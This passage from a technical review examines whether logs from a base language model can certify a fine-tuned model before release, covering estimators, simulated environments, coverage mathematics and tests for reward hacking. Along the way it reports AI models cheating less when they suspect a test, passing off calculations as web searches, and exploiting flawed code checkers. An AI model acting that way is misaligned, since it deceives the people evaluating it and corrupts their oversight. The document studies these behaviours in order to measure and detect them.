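The first sum runs over the N new responses and the second over the n judged base responses. The weights are non-negative and add up to 1.

Because the weights can take any such values, step 3 has a simple solution. It assigns each new response's whole share, 1/N, to the nearest judged response. In effect, it uses the reward model's error on that neighbour to estimate its error on the new response. Xiang and colleagues add a smoothing term, controlled by a parameter λ, that makes the matching less sharp and the computation faster.

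For the toy policy, one judged copy of response C is enough to correct the estimate. Half of the new responses are copies of C and all of them match the judged copy, so it gets a weight of about 0.5 and contributes a correction of −0.40. If the judged sample contains no copy of C, the new copies match A or B instead. The reward model makes no error on those responses, so the estimate stays at 0.71 and the developer can't see the problem from the calculation.

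The method's convergence to the right answer relies on two assumptions. The base policy must sometimes produce responses close in meaning to those of the new policy, and the reward model's error must change gradually, so that responses with similar meanings have similar errors. The first assumption is weaker than the overlap that importance weights require, since a paraphrase counts as a match. The second is harder to accept in a release test. A correct solution to a mathematics problem and one with a wrong final line are close in meaning, but a reward model that misses the mistake may overrate only the wrong one.

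Under a further condition on how densely the base responses cover the space, the error shrinks in proportion to

N^(−1/2) + n^(−1/d₀) + N^(−1/d)

where d is the number of dimensions of the embedding and d₀ is roughly the number of directions in which the responses really vary. If d₀ is 10, halving the middle term takes 1,024 times as many judgements. Xiang and colleagues compress the embeddings to keep these numbers small. They also prove that if the reward model's largest error shrinks towards zero, the estimate converges whatever the weights are.

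OTROPE supplies only an estimate. The rates of convergence contain unknown constants, so they do not yield a lower bound for a particular model.

Xiang and colleagues first tested OTROPE on artificial data, where it had lower errors than PPI, plain reweighting and the doubly robust estimator at every level of difference between the policies. But they gave it an embedding made up of only the two numbers that determined the true reward, apart from random noise, whereas a developer would not know which features of a response matter.

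The tests on real responses are more informative. The task was to estimate how often people would prefer a new model's answers to those of a pool of opponents, using human preferences about other models' answers. A panel of small language models, each with under 15 billion parameters, voted on the new answers. The table gives the average error in percentage points over ten runs. The first two columns use data from RewardBench 2, a test set for reward models, and the last two use data from Chatbot Arena, where people compare chatbots' answers.

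| Method | Claude 3.5 Sonnet and human writers | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 Turbo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reweighting alone | 26.3 | 27.3 | 41.4 | 27.2 |
| Doubly robust | 12.3 | 12.5 | 13.0 | 9.3 |
| PPI | 9.7 | 12.2 | 12.4 | 10.8 |
| OTROPE | 6.6 | 8.8 | 2.9 | 1.3 |
| One large judge, no correction | 16.4 | 15.9 | 15.3 | 22.8 |

The large judge, DeepSeek-V3.1, has 671 billion parameters. A small panel plus human labels on other models' answers therefore beat a much stronger judge without labels. OTROPE needed both the panel and the labels. For the mixture of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and human writers, the panel's votes alone were off by 29.6 points and the matched human labels alone by 25.8.

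However, the comparison is unfair to reweighting. Token probabilities were unavailable, so Xiang and colleagues estimated the importance weights with a classifier, whereas a company that owns both models could compute them exactly. OTROPE's error also varied widely between runs on RewardBench 2. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, its standard deviation was 8.3 points, almost as large as the error itself. Replacing the neural embedding with word counts raised OTROPE's error for GPT-4 from 2.9 to 11.4 points, slightly worse than the doubly robust estimator's 10.5.

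If a developer can get even a few dozen human judgements of the new model, PPI or a plain average of those judgements is the better choice, because both come with a confidence bound. OTROPE is useful when the developer can't get any such judgements and a rough estimate is enough.

### Agents and simulated environments

Direct sampling is harder to defend for agents, which are models that browse websites, run code or use other tools over many steps. Testing a new agent can be expensive and can do irreversible damage. For example, an unreleased agent with access to live systems could leak data or delete files while being tested for those behaviors.

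One way round this is to simulate the environment. Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Autoregressive Diffusion World Models for Off-Policy Evaluation of LLM Agents*, train a world model, a network that predicts how the environment will respond to an action, on the logs of an older agent. They call it ADWM. A simulated episode runs as follows:

1. An encoder turns the first observation, such as a web page, into a vector.
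2. An adapter translates the vector into a form the new agent can read, and the agent writes its action as text.
3. A diffusion model, which starts from random noise and removes it in stages, produces the vector for the next observation.
4. Two further networks predict the reward and whether the episode has ended. If it has not, the agent acts again.

The estimate is the average total reward over many such episodes. Other world models write out each observation one token at a time, so an early mistake affects every token after it. ADWM produces the whole observation at once, although errors can still build up from one step to the next. Liu, Xiong and colleagues train the encoder on the logs because ordinary embeddings may place two observations close together when they differ only by a "not". OTROPE uses ordinary embeddings, so it has no protection against this.

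ADWM also steers each simulated observation towards futures in which the new agent's likely actions fit the logs. In a real environment, the next web page depends on what the agent has done so far, not on which agent acts afterwards. The steering term appears because Liu, Xiong and colleagues treat the old agent's probabilities as unknown and drop them from the reweighting formula. If those probabilities were included, the term would equal 1 and have no effect. Because of this term, even a perfectly trained ADWM would give somewhat distorted rewards.

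The tests of ADWM covered four sets of tasks: answering questions with a search tool, science experiments in a text game, household chores in another text game, and online shopping. Each new agent had five versions, in which random actions replaced 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of its own. Across six comparisons, the rank correlation between ADWM's ranking of the versions and the ranking from real runs ranged from 0.67 to 0.90 and averaged 0.82, where 1 means complete agreement. Self-normalised reweighting averaged 0.48, the doubly robust estimator −0.15 and plain reweighting −0.61, even though these methods had access to the old agent's token probabilities.

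The steering term seemed to help with ranking. In a single run, removing it lowered the correlation on the shopping task from 0.90 to 0.30.

The evidence is still weak. A random ranking of five versions reaches a correlation of 0.9 or more about 4% of the time, and one of the six confidence intervals runs from −0.91 to 1. Agents that differ mainly in how often they act at random are also much easier to rank than two serious candidates for release. Liu, Xiong and colleagues did not check whether the estimated rewards were close to the real ones, and they give no overall error bound, so ADWM cannot certify a policy. Their suggestion to use it to rank candidates, and then run only the best or the hardest to separate in the real environment, seems sensible.

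In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, the technical paper behind OpenAI's replay method, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues use a language model to simulate tools. They use about 120,000 logged sessions in which OpenAI employees worked with a coding agent. When the new agent calls a tool, the simulator writes the reply. To keep the replies realistic, they give the simulator the original session, a copy of the code as it stood at the time, a database of past tool calls and replies, and read-only access to network services.

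A GPT-5.4 judge then compared one real and one simulated continuation of the same session and had to pick the real one. It chose the simulated one 11.6% of the time when the simulator had none of these aids and 49.5% of the time when the simulator had all of them, close to the 50% expected from guessing. This result is much more convincing than a correlation over five artificial agents, but it depends on records that only the developer has.

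### Models that recognise a test

The main objection to direct sampling is that a model may behave well because it suspects it is being tested. Hsu and Arnesen (2026) note in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* that models often state that they are in an evaluation and guess what it is testing.

A model's suspicion that it is being tested invalidates the test only if it changes the model's behaviour, and there is some evidence that it does. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) put Claude Fable 5.2 in an environment that tempts models to cheat. It cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a line stating that the environment measured agent behaviour. The same line barely affected the previous model, Fable 5.1, whose rate went from 57% to 53%. This was a few days' work on one environment,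 and peralice calls it very tentative. If the effect is real, a developer who certified the model with that line in the prompt would get a bound near 7%, and collecting more samples would only tighten the bound around that wrong rate.

Tests can also underestimate how well a model behaves in real use. Hsu and Arnesen compared six models in safety tests and in real use, on long tasks in which agents run into warnings, restrictions or obstacles. All six did worse in the tests. Telling an agent that it was being evaluated made no significant difference. Telling it the purpose of the test greatly improved its results when the stated purpose was correct and greatly worsened them when it was wrong. On these tasks, a lower bound from the test would have been too cautious, but a developer cannot know in advance whether a test will overestimate or underestimate a model's behavior in real use.

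The best reply is to make the test look like ordinary use, which OpenAI does by having the new model answer logged prompts. Williams and colleagues searched GPT-5.2's written reasoning for signs of test awareness. They found mentions of being in an alignment evaluation in 0.018% of real conversations, 0.007% of replayed ones and 26.8% of conversations in a set of tests for scheming. Replays should therefore distort behaviour much less than purpose-built tests, though GPT-5.2 is older than Fable 5.2, the model that changed its behaviour in peralice's experiment. Such searches work only while a model's written reasoning shows what it is considering. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several of the properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening in the institute's pre-release tests.

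The possibility that the model will recognize a test is also a poor reason to prefer reweighting. An importance weight uses the new model's probability of a response given a logged prompt, and direct sampling on that prompt draws from the same distribution. If something in the prompt makes the model suspect a test, that suspicion affects both methods equally. Reweighting has an advantage only in multi-step interactions, where the logs contain real replies from users and tools, while direct sampling may require simulated ones.

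After release, developers can check how well replays predicted real use. Williams and colleagues forecast the rates of 20 kinds of misbehaviour for GPT-5.4 and made similar forecasts retrospectively for earlier releases. In 13 cases where the real rate had changed by at least half, replays predicted the direction of the change 12 times, while OpenAI's usual test on difficult prompts did so 7 times. According to OpenAI, the typical forecast was off by a factor of 1.5. For GPT-5.4, however, the forecasts were no more accurate overall than assuming that the previous model's rates would continue.

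The worst forecast was for a form of reward hacking in which GPT-5.4 passes off calculations as web searches. Replays predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses, but the real rate was 35.2. Williams and colleagues trace most of their large errors to differences between the simulated and real environments. They estimate that with a perfect simulation, no forecast would have been off by more than a factor of about 2.5. A confidence bound computed from the replays would have covered only sampling error, so a developer who wants a certificate also has to allow for simulation error, based on how far off earlier forecasts were.

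Rare failures are hard to measure even in a perfect simulation. If n responses contain no failure, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is about 3/n, so ruling out a rate above one in 100,000 takes about 300,000 clean responses. OpenAI does not expect its replays to measure anything rarer than one in 200,000 messages. Williams and colleagues suggest choosing more of the prompts likely to cause trouble and then correcting for that choice. This correction would require weights, but they would depend only on how the developer picked the prompts, so the developer could keep them small. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) lists replays as one method among several, alongside fixed tests, monitoring and adversarial audits.

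## Whether base-model logs cover a fine-tuned language model

Weights that correct for a choice of prompts can stay small, but the weight of a whole response is the product of its tokens' probability ratios, so it can grow quickly with length. In an example from *Mathematical Formulations of Rollout Correction Methods in verl* (Li, 2025), a new policy makes each token of a response 1.1 times as likely as the base policy did, which gives a weight of 2.6 after 10 tokens and 13,780 after 100.

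The coverage coefficient multiplies in the same way. Let c be the average squared ratio for the next token under the base policy, and suppose that c is the same whatever text came before. For a response of T tokens,

C = c^T

With c = 1.05 and T = 400, C is about 3 × 10⁸. A log of a million responses would then have an expected effective sample size below one. *VESPO* (Shen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) notes that this exponential growth makes plain reweighting impractical even for training, where a developer can tolerate some error.

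A coefficient of 1.05 per token corresponds to a modest change. Suppose every token is a choice between two words, and the base policy picks each with equal probability. If the new policy picks the first word 61% of the time, c is 1.05. After 400 such choices, a typical base response has a weight of about 1/29,000 and a typical new response has a weight of about 24,000. The new policy gives responses with a weight above 800 more than three quarters of the time, but a log of 10,000 base responses contains on average about one of them.

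### How many logs are enough

The coefficient C overstates the problem, because it measures the variance of the estimate, and a few freak responses can dominate a variance. Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The Sample Size Required in Importance Sampling*, prove that the number of logs needed for an accurate estimate is roughly

n ≈ e^KL

This number is both necessary and sufficient when the logarithm of the weight stays close to its average under the new policy. To see why a smaller log fails, let the log contain n = e^(KL − t) responses, where t measures how far it falls short, and suppose that every response has a reward of 1, so that the new policy's true average reward is 1.

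1. Weights average 1 under the base policy, so at most a fraction 1/a of base responses can have a weight of a or more.
2. Set a = e^(KL − t/2). The chance that the log contains even one such response is at most n/a = e^(−t/2).
3. The remaining responses contribute, on average, only the share of the new policy's behaviour that has weights below a. If the log-weights stay close to their average, that share is small.
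4. The estimate is therefore usually far below 1.

The table converts KL divergences into numbers of logs.

| KL of the whole response (nats) | KL per token over 400 tokens | Logs needed |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.0125 | 150 |
| 10 | 0.025 | 22,000 |
| 20 | 0.05 | 490 million |
| 50 | 0.125 | 5 × 10²¹ |

These figures are order-of-magnitude estimates. In the two-word example, the KL divergence is 10.1 nats, which gives 24,000 logs, but the log-weights have a standard deviation of 4.4 nats. Adding one standard deviation to the divergence gives 2 million logs. C is much larger, at 3 × 10⁸, because it depends mostly on responses in which about 71% of the choices are the first word. The new policy almost never writes those responses, so they hardly affect its average reward.

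*Importance Sampling and Necessary Sample Size* (Sanz-Alonso, 2016) shows that the χ² condition does matter for estimating C, the average weight under the new policy. With fewer than about χ² logged samples, at least half the time either the weights add up to too much or the estimate of C is wrong. A log that is too small for the χ² condition is therefore also too small to estimate χ², so a developer who wants to know C has to sample the new policy.

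The e^KL rule fails for the toy policy of the earlier sections. The policy's KL divergence is 1.72 nats, so six logs should be enough under the rule, but six logs contain response C only 6% of the time. The rule fails because the policy's log-weights are not close to their average. Half of its responses have a weight of 50, and the rest have weights near or below 1. Chatterjee and Diaconis give a separate theorem for estimating how often the new policy does one particular thing. It uses the KL divergence between the base policy and the new policy's behaviour in those cases alone. For response C this is log(1/0.01) = 4.6 nats, or 100 logs. Even 100 logs miss response C 37% of the time, so a developer would want several times that number.

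### What is known about the divergence

The total KL divergence of a response is the sum of the divergences at each token, averaged over text that the new policy writes, as *Sparse but Critical* (2026) sets out for a base model and its fine-tuned version. Fine-tuning doesn't change every position equally, so multiplying the divergence at one position by the length can give the wrong total. *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026) uses MATH-500, a set of competition problems, to compare models before and after reinforcement learning, and finds that the divergence is largest in the first tokens of the response and then falls sharply.

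This helps the case for logs, because C would not grow with response length if fine-tuning changed only the opening. Suppose training raises the probability of one opening phrase from 1% to 90% and changes nothing after it. C is then about 81 for a response of any length, and 10,000 logs are worth about 120 responses from the new policy.

The small divergence per token that remains after the opening can add up to a large total over a long response. Suppose a fine-tuned model has 3 nats of divergence in the opening and its responses run for another 4,000 tokens. If the later divergence is 0.001 nats per token, the total is 7 nats, and the evaluation needs about 1,100 logs. At 0.005 nats per token, the total is 23 nats, and the evaluation needs about 10 billion logs. Both rates would look like zero on a graph scaled to show the opening.

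In the most direct test of logged chat data, Landesberg and Narayan (*Causal Judge Evaluation*, 2025) used Llama 3.3 70B's responses to 4,961 Chatbot Arena prompts to evaluate other policies. For the same model with a different system prompt (the developer's standing instructions), the effective sample size was 0.6% of the logged responses, or about 30. It was 0.7% for a larger Llama model and 0.4% for a policy told to be unhelpful.

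None of these policies was a fine-tuned version of the base model, so the results don't measure the effect of fine-tuning. But a new system prompt is a fairly ordinary change, and it left almost none of the log usable.

### What the estimators return when coverage fails

A developer who doesn't know that the log lacks coverage will still get an estimate from it. The table shows estimates of the toy policy's reward from a log of 100 responses that has no copies of response C and has A and B in their usual proportions. The toy policy's true reward is 0.31, and the base policy's is 0.455.

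| Method | Result |
|---|---|
| Plain reweighting | 0.26 |
| Self-normalised reweighting | 0.52 |
| Doubly robust estimate | 0.71 |
| Clipped bound, threshold 1 | 0.11 |

Plain reweighting gives a low estimate because half of the new policy's behaviour is missing from the logs and counts as zero. The estimate is close to the right answer here only because response C scores close to zero. Plain reweighting also gives 0.26 for the average score, where the right answer is 0.71.

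Self-normalised reweighting divides by the sum of the weights, which in effect assumes that the missing responses are as good as the logged ones. Its estimate of 0.52 looks plausible and is higher than the base policy's true reward, so a developer who relied on it would release a policy worse than the base. Chatterjee and Diaconis construct a more extreme case, with a KL divergence of 20 nats and 22,000 logs. The self-normalised estimate of their reward is exactly 1 with probability above 99%, even though the correct value is near zero if the log-weights stay close to their average.

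The reward model makes no error on responses A and B, so the correction in the doubly robust estimate is zero and the estimate keeps the model's overly high score. OTROPE, which Xiang and colleagues designed to avoid importance weights, also returns 0.71 on such a log.

Only the clipped bound is safe, and it is too low to be useful. A certificate should give a low bound when coverage is poor, but almost every release decision then ends in "No Solution Found".

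A developer can easily check for missing coverage by averaging the weights, which should come to about 1. In this log they average 0.5, so half of the new policy's behaviour is missing. Plain reweighting leaves this visible, but self-normalisation hides it by rescaling the weights to average 1. The check isn't conclusive, since a log can lack a response that the new policy gives 2% of the time and still have an average weight of 0.98.

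### Low estimates of harm

An estimate that is too low is safe for reward but dangerous for harm. If response C is the harmful one, the estimated harm rate is zero because the log doesn't contain C, even though the policy does harm half the time. The developer should instead bound the rate of harmless responses from below. The harmless responses in this log have a total weight of only 0.5, so no valid bound computed from them would rule out a harm rate of 50%.

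Researchers at EleutherAI found the same kind of error in an experiment on reward hacking. They fine-tuned GPT-OSS-20b on coding problems whose automatic checkers had exploitable flaws. To estimate how often the model would exploit a flaw unprompted, they started its reasoning with a few words written by a second model trained to exploit such flaws. They reweighted the results by how likely the first model was to write those words itself, then compared the estimates with the rates from ordinary sampling.

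| Checkpoint | Estimated exploit rate | Measured exploit rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0000003% | 0.029% |
| 6 | 0.005% | 0.30% |
| 15 | 0.000005% | 0.45% |
| 25 | 0.031% | 1.1% |
| 44 | 1.2% | 6.6% |
| 76 | 140% | 35% |
| 228 | 110% | 61% |

Up to checkpoint 25, the estimates were too low by factors of about 35 to 100,000. At later checkpoints they were too high, and some exceeded 100%, which is impossible for a rate.

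The early estimates failed because they relied on responses with borrowed openings about cheating, whereas the model had mostly found the flaws by accident while trying to solve the problem. The borrowed openings rarely led to exploits of that kind. At checkpoint 15, the model's reasoning contained no word such as "exploit" or "bypass" in 62.5% of the 56 exploits that ordinary sampling found.

The experiment didn't use a base model's logs, and the training was supervised rather than reinforcement learning. A base model's logs would probably do worse, because EleutherAI chose its openings to make exploits common, and those logs may contain none. The researchers could predict from the trend in the estimates which kinds of exploit would become common, but the task was mainly to distinguish a model trained on exploits from models that weren't.

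### Why a high effective sample size proves little

Developers often check coverage by computing the effective sample size from the logged weights. For the toy policy, it should be 4%. In the log of 100 responses without response C, it is 69%. Coverage looks adequate there because C, the response that would have shown the problem, is missing.

Dutta, Liu and Tang, in *Clarifying Uncertainty Quantification in Off-Policy Evaluation*, make a different objection. The measure approximates the accuracy of self-normalised reweighting, but researchers use it as if it described the accuracy of any estimate. Two estimates can share the same weights and have very different errors, because the error also depends on how much the rewards vary. In the toy policy, plain reweighting of 1,000 logs gives a standard error of 0.14 for the average score and 0.017 for the average true reward, although the weights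 are identical. The measure has no clear meaning for methods that predict rewards with a model instead of reweighting.

The result also depends on which formula is used. Sanz-Alonso proposes a version based on KL divergence for cases where the weights have infinite variance, and it gives 18% for the toy policy instead of 4%.

Dutta and colleagues recommend reporting confidence intervals instead, and using simulations to check how often they contain the right answer. This is better, but an interval computed from the spread of the logged data has the same flaw. Chatterjee and Diaconis show this with 100 coin flips, where the base policy's coin is fair and the new policy's lands heads 70% of the time. With up to a million samples, the estimated standard deviation stayed fairly small even when the actual error was large. The clipped bound doesn't have this flaw because it is valid for every sample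 size, whatever the log contains.

They suggest checking the largest weight's share of the total, averaged over many simulated logs, and accepting the estimate if that share is below about 1%. This catches many failures, but they point out that it misses a case much like response C. If the base policy gave response C once in a million times, the average share in logs of 1,000 responses would be about 0.3%, and the estimate would pass the test.

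Landesberg and Narayan found that weighted logs can have a high effective sample size and still be poor at comparing policies. They replaced the raw weights with smoother ones that depended on a cheap judge's score for each response, which raised the effective sample size from below 1% to between 82% and 95% for the three policies that differed from the base. But when they used the weighted logs to pick the better of two policies, they were right 47% of the time, slightly worse than guessing. They were right 94% of the time when they instead scored fresh responses with the same judge, after calibrating it against GPT-5's ratings.

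Their explanation is that the base policy rarely visits the region where the new policy's typical responses lie. Their own figures only partly support this. For the changed system prompt, 49% of the logged responses fell in that region. In their formula for the smallest possible error, this share increases the error by a factor of only 1.3, while the total factor they report is 60. Most of the rest must come from a mismatch between the policies inside the region, as the raw weights had shown.

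A simpler explanation is that smoothing made the weights nearly equal. With an effective sample size of 95%, a weighted average can differ from the unweighted average of the logged rewards by at most 0.23 standard deviations of the reward. The estimates for all the policies were therefore close to the base policy's reward. Setting every weight to 1 would give an effective sample size of 100%, but the estimate would then be the base policy's average reward.

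### Faults in the probabilities

All the guarantees so far assume that the developer knows the exact probability with which the base policy gave each response. In practice, the recorded probabilities can be wrong for two common reasons.

Top-p sampling, which many chatbots use to avoid odd words, can prevent some of a fine-tuned model's responses from ever appearing in the base model's logs. At each step, the system keeps the most likely tokens until their probabilities add up to p, say 0.95, and discards the rest. The logs therefore never show a discarded token being chosen at that step. If the new policy picks a token outside the base policy's kept set once in 1,000 tokens on average, only about 67% of its 400-token responses could have appeared in the logs.

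Responses missing from the logs only lower the estimate if rewards are non-negative and the logged probabilities are correct, as explained in the earlier section on certificates. The model's raw probabilities are too low, because top-p discards some tokens and makes the others more likely. If the kept tokens have a total probability of 0.99 on average, the true probability of a 400-token response is about 56 times its raw probability. A developer who divides by the raw probability gets weights about 56 times too large and may certify a bad policy. The developer should instead record the probabilities after top-p has been applied, and compute the new policy's probabilities under its own sampling settings.

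The other fault arises because companies usually generate responses with one program and train with another, and the two can give different probabilities for the same model. Li lists differences in numerical precision and in the software that runs the model as causes. Shen and colleagues add that the problem is worse in mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only some parts of the network, because the two programs may choose different parts. An error of 0.01 nats per token, always in the same direction, changes the weight of a 400-token response by a factor of about 55.

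As a check, Landesberg and Narayan included the base model itself, with a different random seed, among the policies in their benchmark. Every weight should have been 1 and the effective sample size 100%, but the effective sample size was 26%. They suspect inconsistent tokenisation, randomness in the provider's system, or a difference between how that system generates text and how it scores it.

Normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 1.2 nats in a response's log-probability would be enough to cause such a loss. Even if these errors average zero on the logarithmic scale, they roughly double the average weight, because an error of +1.2 nats raises a weight by more than an error of −1.2 nats lowers it. A certificate computed from such weights could be far too high for a policy identical to the base.

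A company that owns both models can fix these faults. It can save the sampling probabilities with each response and compute the new policy's probabilities with the same software. To test the setup, it can first evaluate the base policy on the base policy's own logs, where every importance weight should be 1. Outside users who see only a provider's text can't do any of this.

### Policies that the logs do cover

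C does not grow exponentially with response length for every new policy. For example, best-of-N selection changes a model's behaviour considerably, but its importance weights never exceed N, however long the responses are.

To see why, rank the base policy's responses to a prompt by score, and let u be the fraction that score lower than a given response. If there are no ties, this response wins when the other N − 1 draws all score lower, which has probability u^(N−1), and any of the N draws could be the winner. Its weight is therefore

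w = N u^(N−1)

Under the base policy, u is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1, so

C = ∫₀¹ N² u^(2N−2) du = N²/(2N − 1)

This is about N/2 for large N. It is 4.3 for N = 8 and 128 for N = 256. Ties can only make it smaller. For the toy prompt, where responses often repeat, it is 3.2 at N = 8.

Schweisthal, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Best-of-N Policy Evaluation for Inference-Time Alignment*, use this structure to estimate the true reward of best-of-N from logs, without knowing any response's probability:

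1. For each logged prompt, draw a pool of extra responses from the base policy and score them.
2. Count how many of them score below the logged response, and compute its weight from that rank.
3. Use a reward predictor to estimate the reward of the best-of-N winner from the pool.
4. Correct this estimate with the logged response's true reward, multiplied by its weight, as in other doubly robust methods.

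The weight estimate is correct on average for any pool of at least N − 1 responses, and the same pool can be used for every N being considered. The method also avoids the software faults above because it uses ranks instead of probabilities.

The test used artificial data with 4,096 logged responses and a reward predictor that overrated rare, bad responses. The table shows the width of the 95% confidence intervals and how often they contained the true value.

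| Method | Width, N = 8 | Correct, N = 8 | Width, N = 256 | Correct, N = 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward predictor alone | 0.003 | 0% | 0.004 | 0% |
| Reweighting | 0.097 | 94.0% | 0.377 | 88.7% |
| Doubly robust | 0.052 | 94.7% | 0.455 | 94.0% |

The logs corrected a badly wrong reward predictor, but at N = 256 the intervals were too wide for most decisions. The doubly robust interval was also the widest there, because a large N selects the responses on which the predictor errs most.

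The GSM8K experiments used three small models and two reward models. With the weaker reward model, the score kept rising with N while accuracy peaked and then fell. The safest rule for choosing N computes lower bounds on the improvement for all values of N together, and keeps N = 1 if none is positive. For Qwen3.5-4B, this rule chose a harmful N less often than taking the N with the highest estimate did.

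Their guarantee holds only approximately, for large logs. An exact guarantee is possible because the weights have a known limit. With exact weights, rewards between 0 and 1 and 10,000 logs, the empirical Bernstein bound would subtract at most about 0.06 from the estimate at N = 8, compared with 0.53 at N = 256. So a company could use its old logs to certify a best-of-N system with a modest N, for free text of any length. This is the clearest case in which the advocates of logs are right, though the system must generate N responses for every answer. The limit on the weights does not carry over to a model trained to imitate best-of-N, since that model may differ from what it imitates.

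### Small updates and short answers

Certification from logs should also work if fine-tuning barely changes the model, but for long responses the change must be very small. To keep C below 10 over 400 tokens, the coefficient per token must be below 1.0058. In the two-word example, fine-tuning could then raise a word's probability from 50% to at most 53.8%. For responses of 4,000 tokens, the limit is 51.2%.

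Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Stable Asynchrony*, give some idea of how quickly real training uses up this allowance. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics problems with responses from a copy of the model that was up to ten training steps old. The effective sample size declined and then collapsed, after which the two policies drifted far apart and accuracy dropped sharply. This was partly because noisy importance weights led to bad updates, which made the weights noisier still. A lag of ten steps was tolerable for a while, but the base policy in a release decision is usually much further back.

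Landesberg and Narayan suggest that base-model logs may still be enough for short outputs, near-copies of the base model and choices between tools, although their main benchmark covers only open-ended chat. The arithmetic for tool choices supports this. If a model chooses one of 20 tools, and the base policy chooses each at least 1% of the time, no weight can exceed 100, so C cannot exceed 100 either. A log of 100,000 choices is then worth at least 1,000 direct samples. The model's written explanation of its choice could have a C in the millions, so a developer should use the logs to certify only the choice and test the explanation another way.

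Developers can also plan ahead by collecting more varied logs. If the base policy gave response C 10% of the time instead of 1%, with A and B reduced in proportion, the toy policy's coefficient would fall from 25.4 to 2.9. But during logging, users would get the bad response ten times as often, and the average true reward would fall from 0.455 to 0.42.

For free text, it is better to explore by logging responses from several plausible models. Random words would be useless because the new policy would never write them. Suppose a company sends 10% of its traffic to an intermediate checkpoint and divides by the mixture's probability of each response. That probability is at least a tenth of the checkpoint's, so the new policy's C is at most ten times its C relative to the checkpoint. This helps a lot if the checkpoint is close to the final model, but it also exposes users to an uncertified model,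 which is the risk that evaluation from logs was meant to avoid.

### A measurement that would settle the matter

Checking whether the logs provide coverage for a particular pair of models takes little compute. The developer generates a few hundred responses from the new policy to logged prompts and computes each one's log-weight, using the same software and sampling settings that produced the logs. The average log-weight estimates the KL divergence. If the log-weights have a standard deviation of 4.4 nats, as in the two-word example, 400 responses give an estimate with a standard error of about 0.2 nats.

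The individual weights are even more informative than their average. By the first step of the proof above, a log of n responses probably contains no example of behaviour whose weight is far above n. For a million logged responses, that limit is ln(1,000,000), or about 13.8 nats. If most of the new policy's responses have log-weights well above this, no estimator can certify the policy from the logs without extra assumptions. Certification has a reasonable chance of succeeding if nearly all the log-weights are below 9 nats.

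To settle the general dispute, researchers would need to make the same measurement on many fine-tuned models and break down the results by response length, kind of training and strength of the penalty for leaving the base policy. They could then use the reward-model score as the reward, since direct sampling gives its true average almost exactly, and check how close the clipped bound comes to that average with logs of different sizes. Landesberg and Narayan's benchmark has nearly the right design, but it would need fine-tuned versions of the base model instead of other models and prompts, and probabilities that give an identical model a weight of 1.

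## Whether a bound under the reward model can expose reward hacking

If the logs cover the new policy and the clipped bound is close to the policy's average score, the bound correctly certifies the reward-model score. The developer still does not know whether true reward went up. In the toy case, the new policy passes at 10,000 logged responses, with a bound of 0.55 against the base policy's 0.463, but true reward falls from 0.455 to 0.31.

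### Four combinations of score and truth

A new policy can have a higher or lower score than the base policy, and a higher or lower true reward. The table gives an example of each combination for the toy prompt, with the score first and the true reward second.

| Score | True reward | Example | If the certificate passes | If it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Higher | Higher | Always response B (0.60, 0.60) | A good policy passes | The data were too few to certify a good policy |
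| Higher | Lower | New policy (0.71, 0.31) | The bound is correct and the policy is hacking | The data were too few, which happens to keep a bad policy out |
| Lower | Higher | 70% A, 30% B (0.46, 0.46) | The bound is wrong, which has probability at most δ | The reward model's error blocks a good policy |
| Lower | Lower | Always response A (0.40, 0.40) | The bound is wrong, which has probability at most δ | The test rightly rejects a bad policy |

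The policy in the third row differs from the base policy only in never giving response C. Its score drops slightly because the reward model overrates C.

Passing is strong evidence against the last two rows, but it cannot distinguish between the first two. The developer of the toy policy can be 99.9% confident that the score has improved. More logs would raise that confidence without making hacking any less likely. HC-RLHF's safety test has the same limitation, since it bounds the output of a learned cost model.

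*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) describes an automatic procedure that revised a production system's prompt to score better with a language-model judge. One revision raised the share of explanations the judge accepted from 23.1% to 80.0% by copying the judge's preferred vocabulary, but the system's precision at identifying defects did not change. A certificate based on the judge's verdicts would have been correct but useless to someone who cared about defects.

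### A test that can flag hacking

Reward hacking raises a policy's score under the reward model but lowers its true reward. Flagging it therefore requires both a lower bound on the new policy's score that is above the base policy's score and an upper bound on the new policy's true reward that is below the base policy's true reward.

The clipped bound cannot supply the second one directly, because clipping lowers the average, which is harmless in a lower bound but would make an upper bound too low. The remedy is to turn the reward upside down:

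1. Scale the true reward r to lie between 0 and 1, and let h = 1 − r be the shortfall from a perfect response.
2. Weight each logged shortfall as usual, and apply the clipped bound to the values w × h. This gives a number ℓ that is at most the new policy's average shortfall with probability at least 1 − δ.
3. The average true reward is 1 minus the average shortfall, so it is at most 1 − ℓ with the same probability.

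Waudby-Smith and colleagues call this the mirroring trick and credit Thomas and colleagues with first using it in off-policy evaluation. A response missing from the logs adds nothing to the average shortfall, so the method in effect gives it a perfect score. Poor coverage can therefore hide reward hacking, but it cannot cause a false alarm.

For the toy policy the average shortfall is 0.69, and almost two thirds of it comes from response C, where each copy contributes 50 × 0.9 = 45. With 10,000 judged responses, a clipping threshold of 45 and δ = 0.05, the upper bound on true reward is

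1 − (0.69 − 0.12 − 0.04) ≈ 0.47

This is above 0.455, so there is no flag. With 20,000 responses the upper bound falls to about 0.415 and the developer can flag the policy. The crossover comes at about 11,700 responses, or 117 copies of C. (The base policy's own averages also have to be estimated, but their standard errors are below 0.001 here.)

The probability of a false flag is at most δ, not 2δ. If a policy isn't hacking, then either its score has not risen or its true reward has not fallen. A flag would then require the bound on that quantity to be wrong, which happens with probability at most δ.

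The human judgements are the main expense. A sample of 1,000 judged responses contains only about ten copies of C, which is too few to give a useful bound at any clipping threshold.

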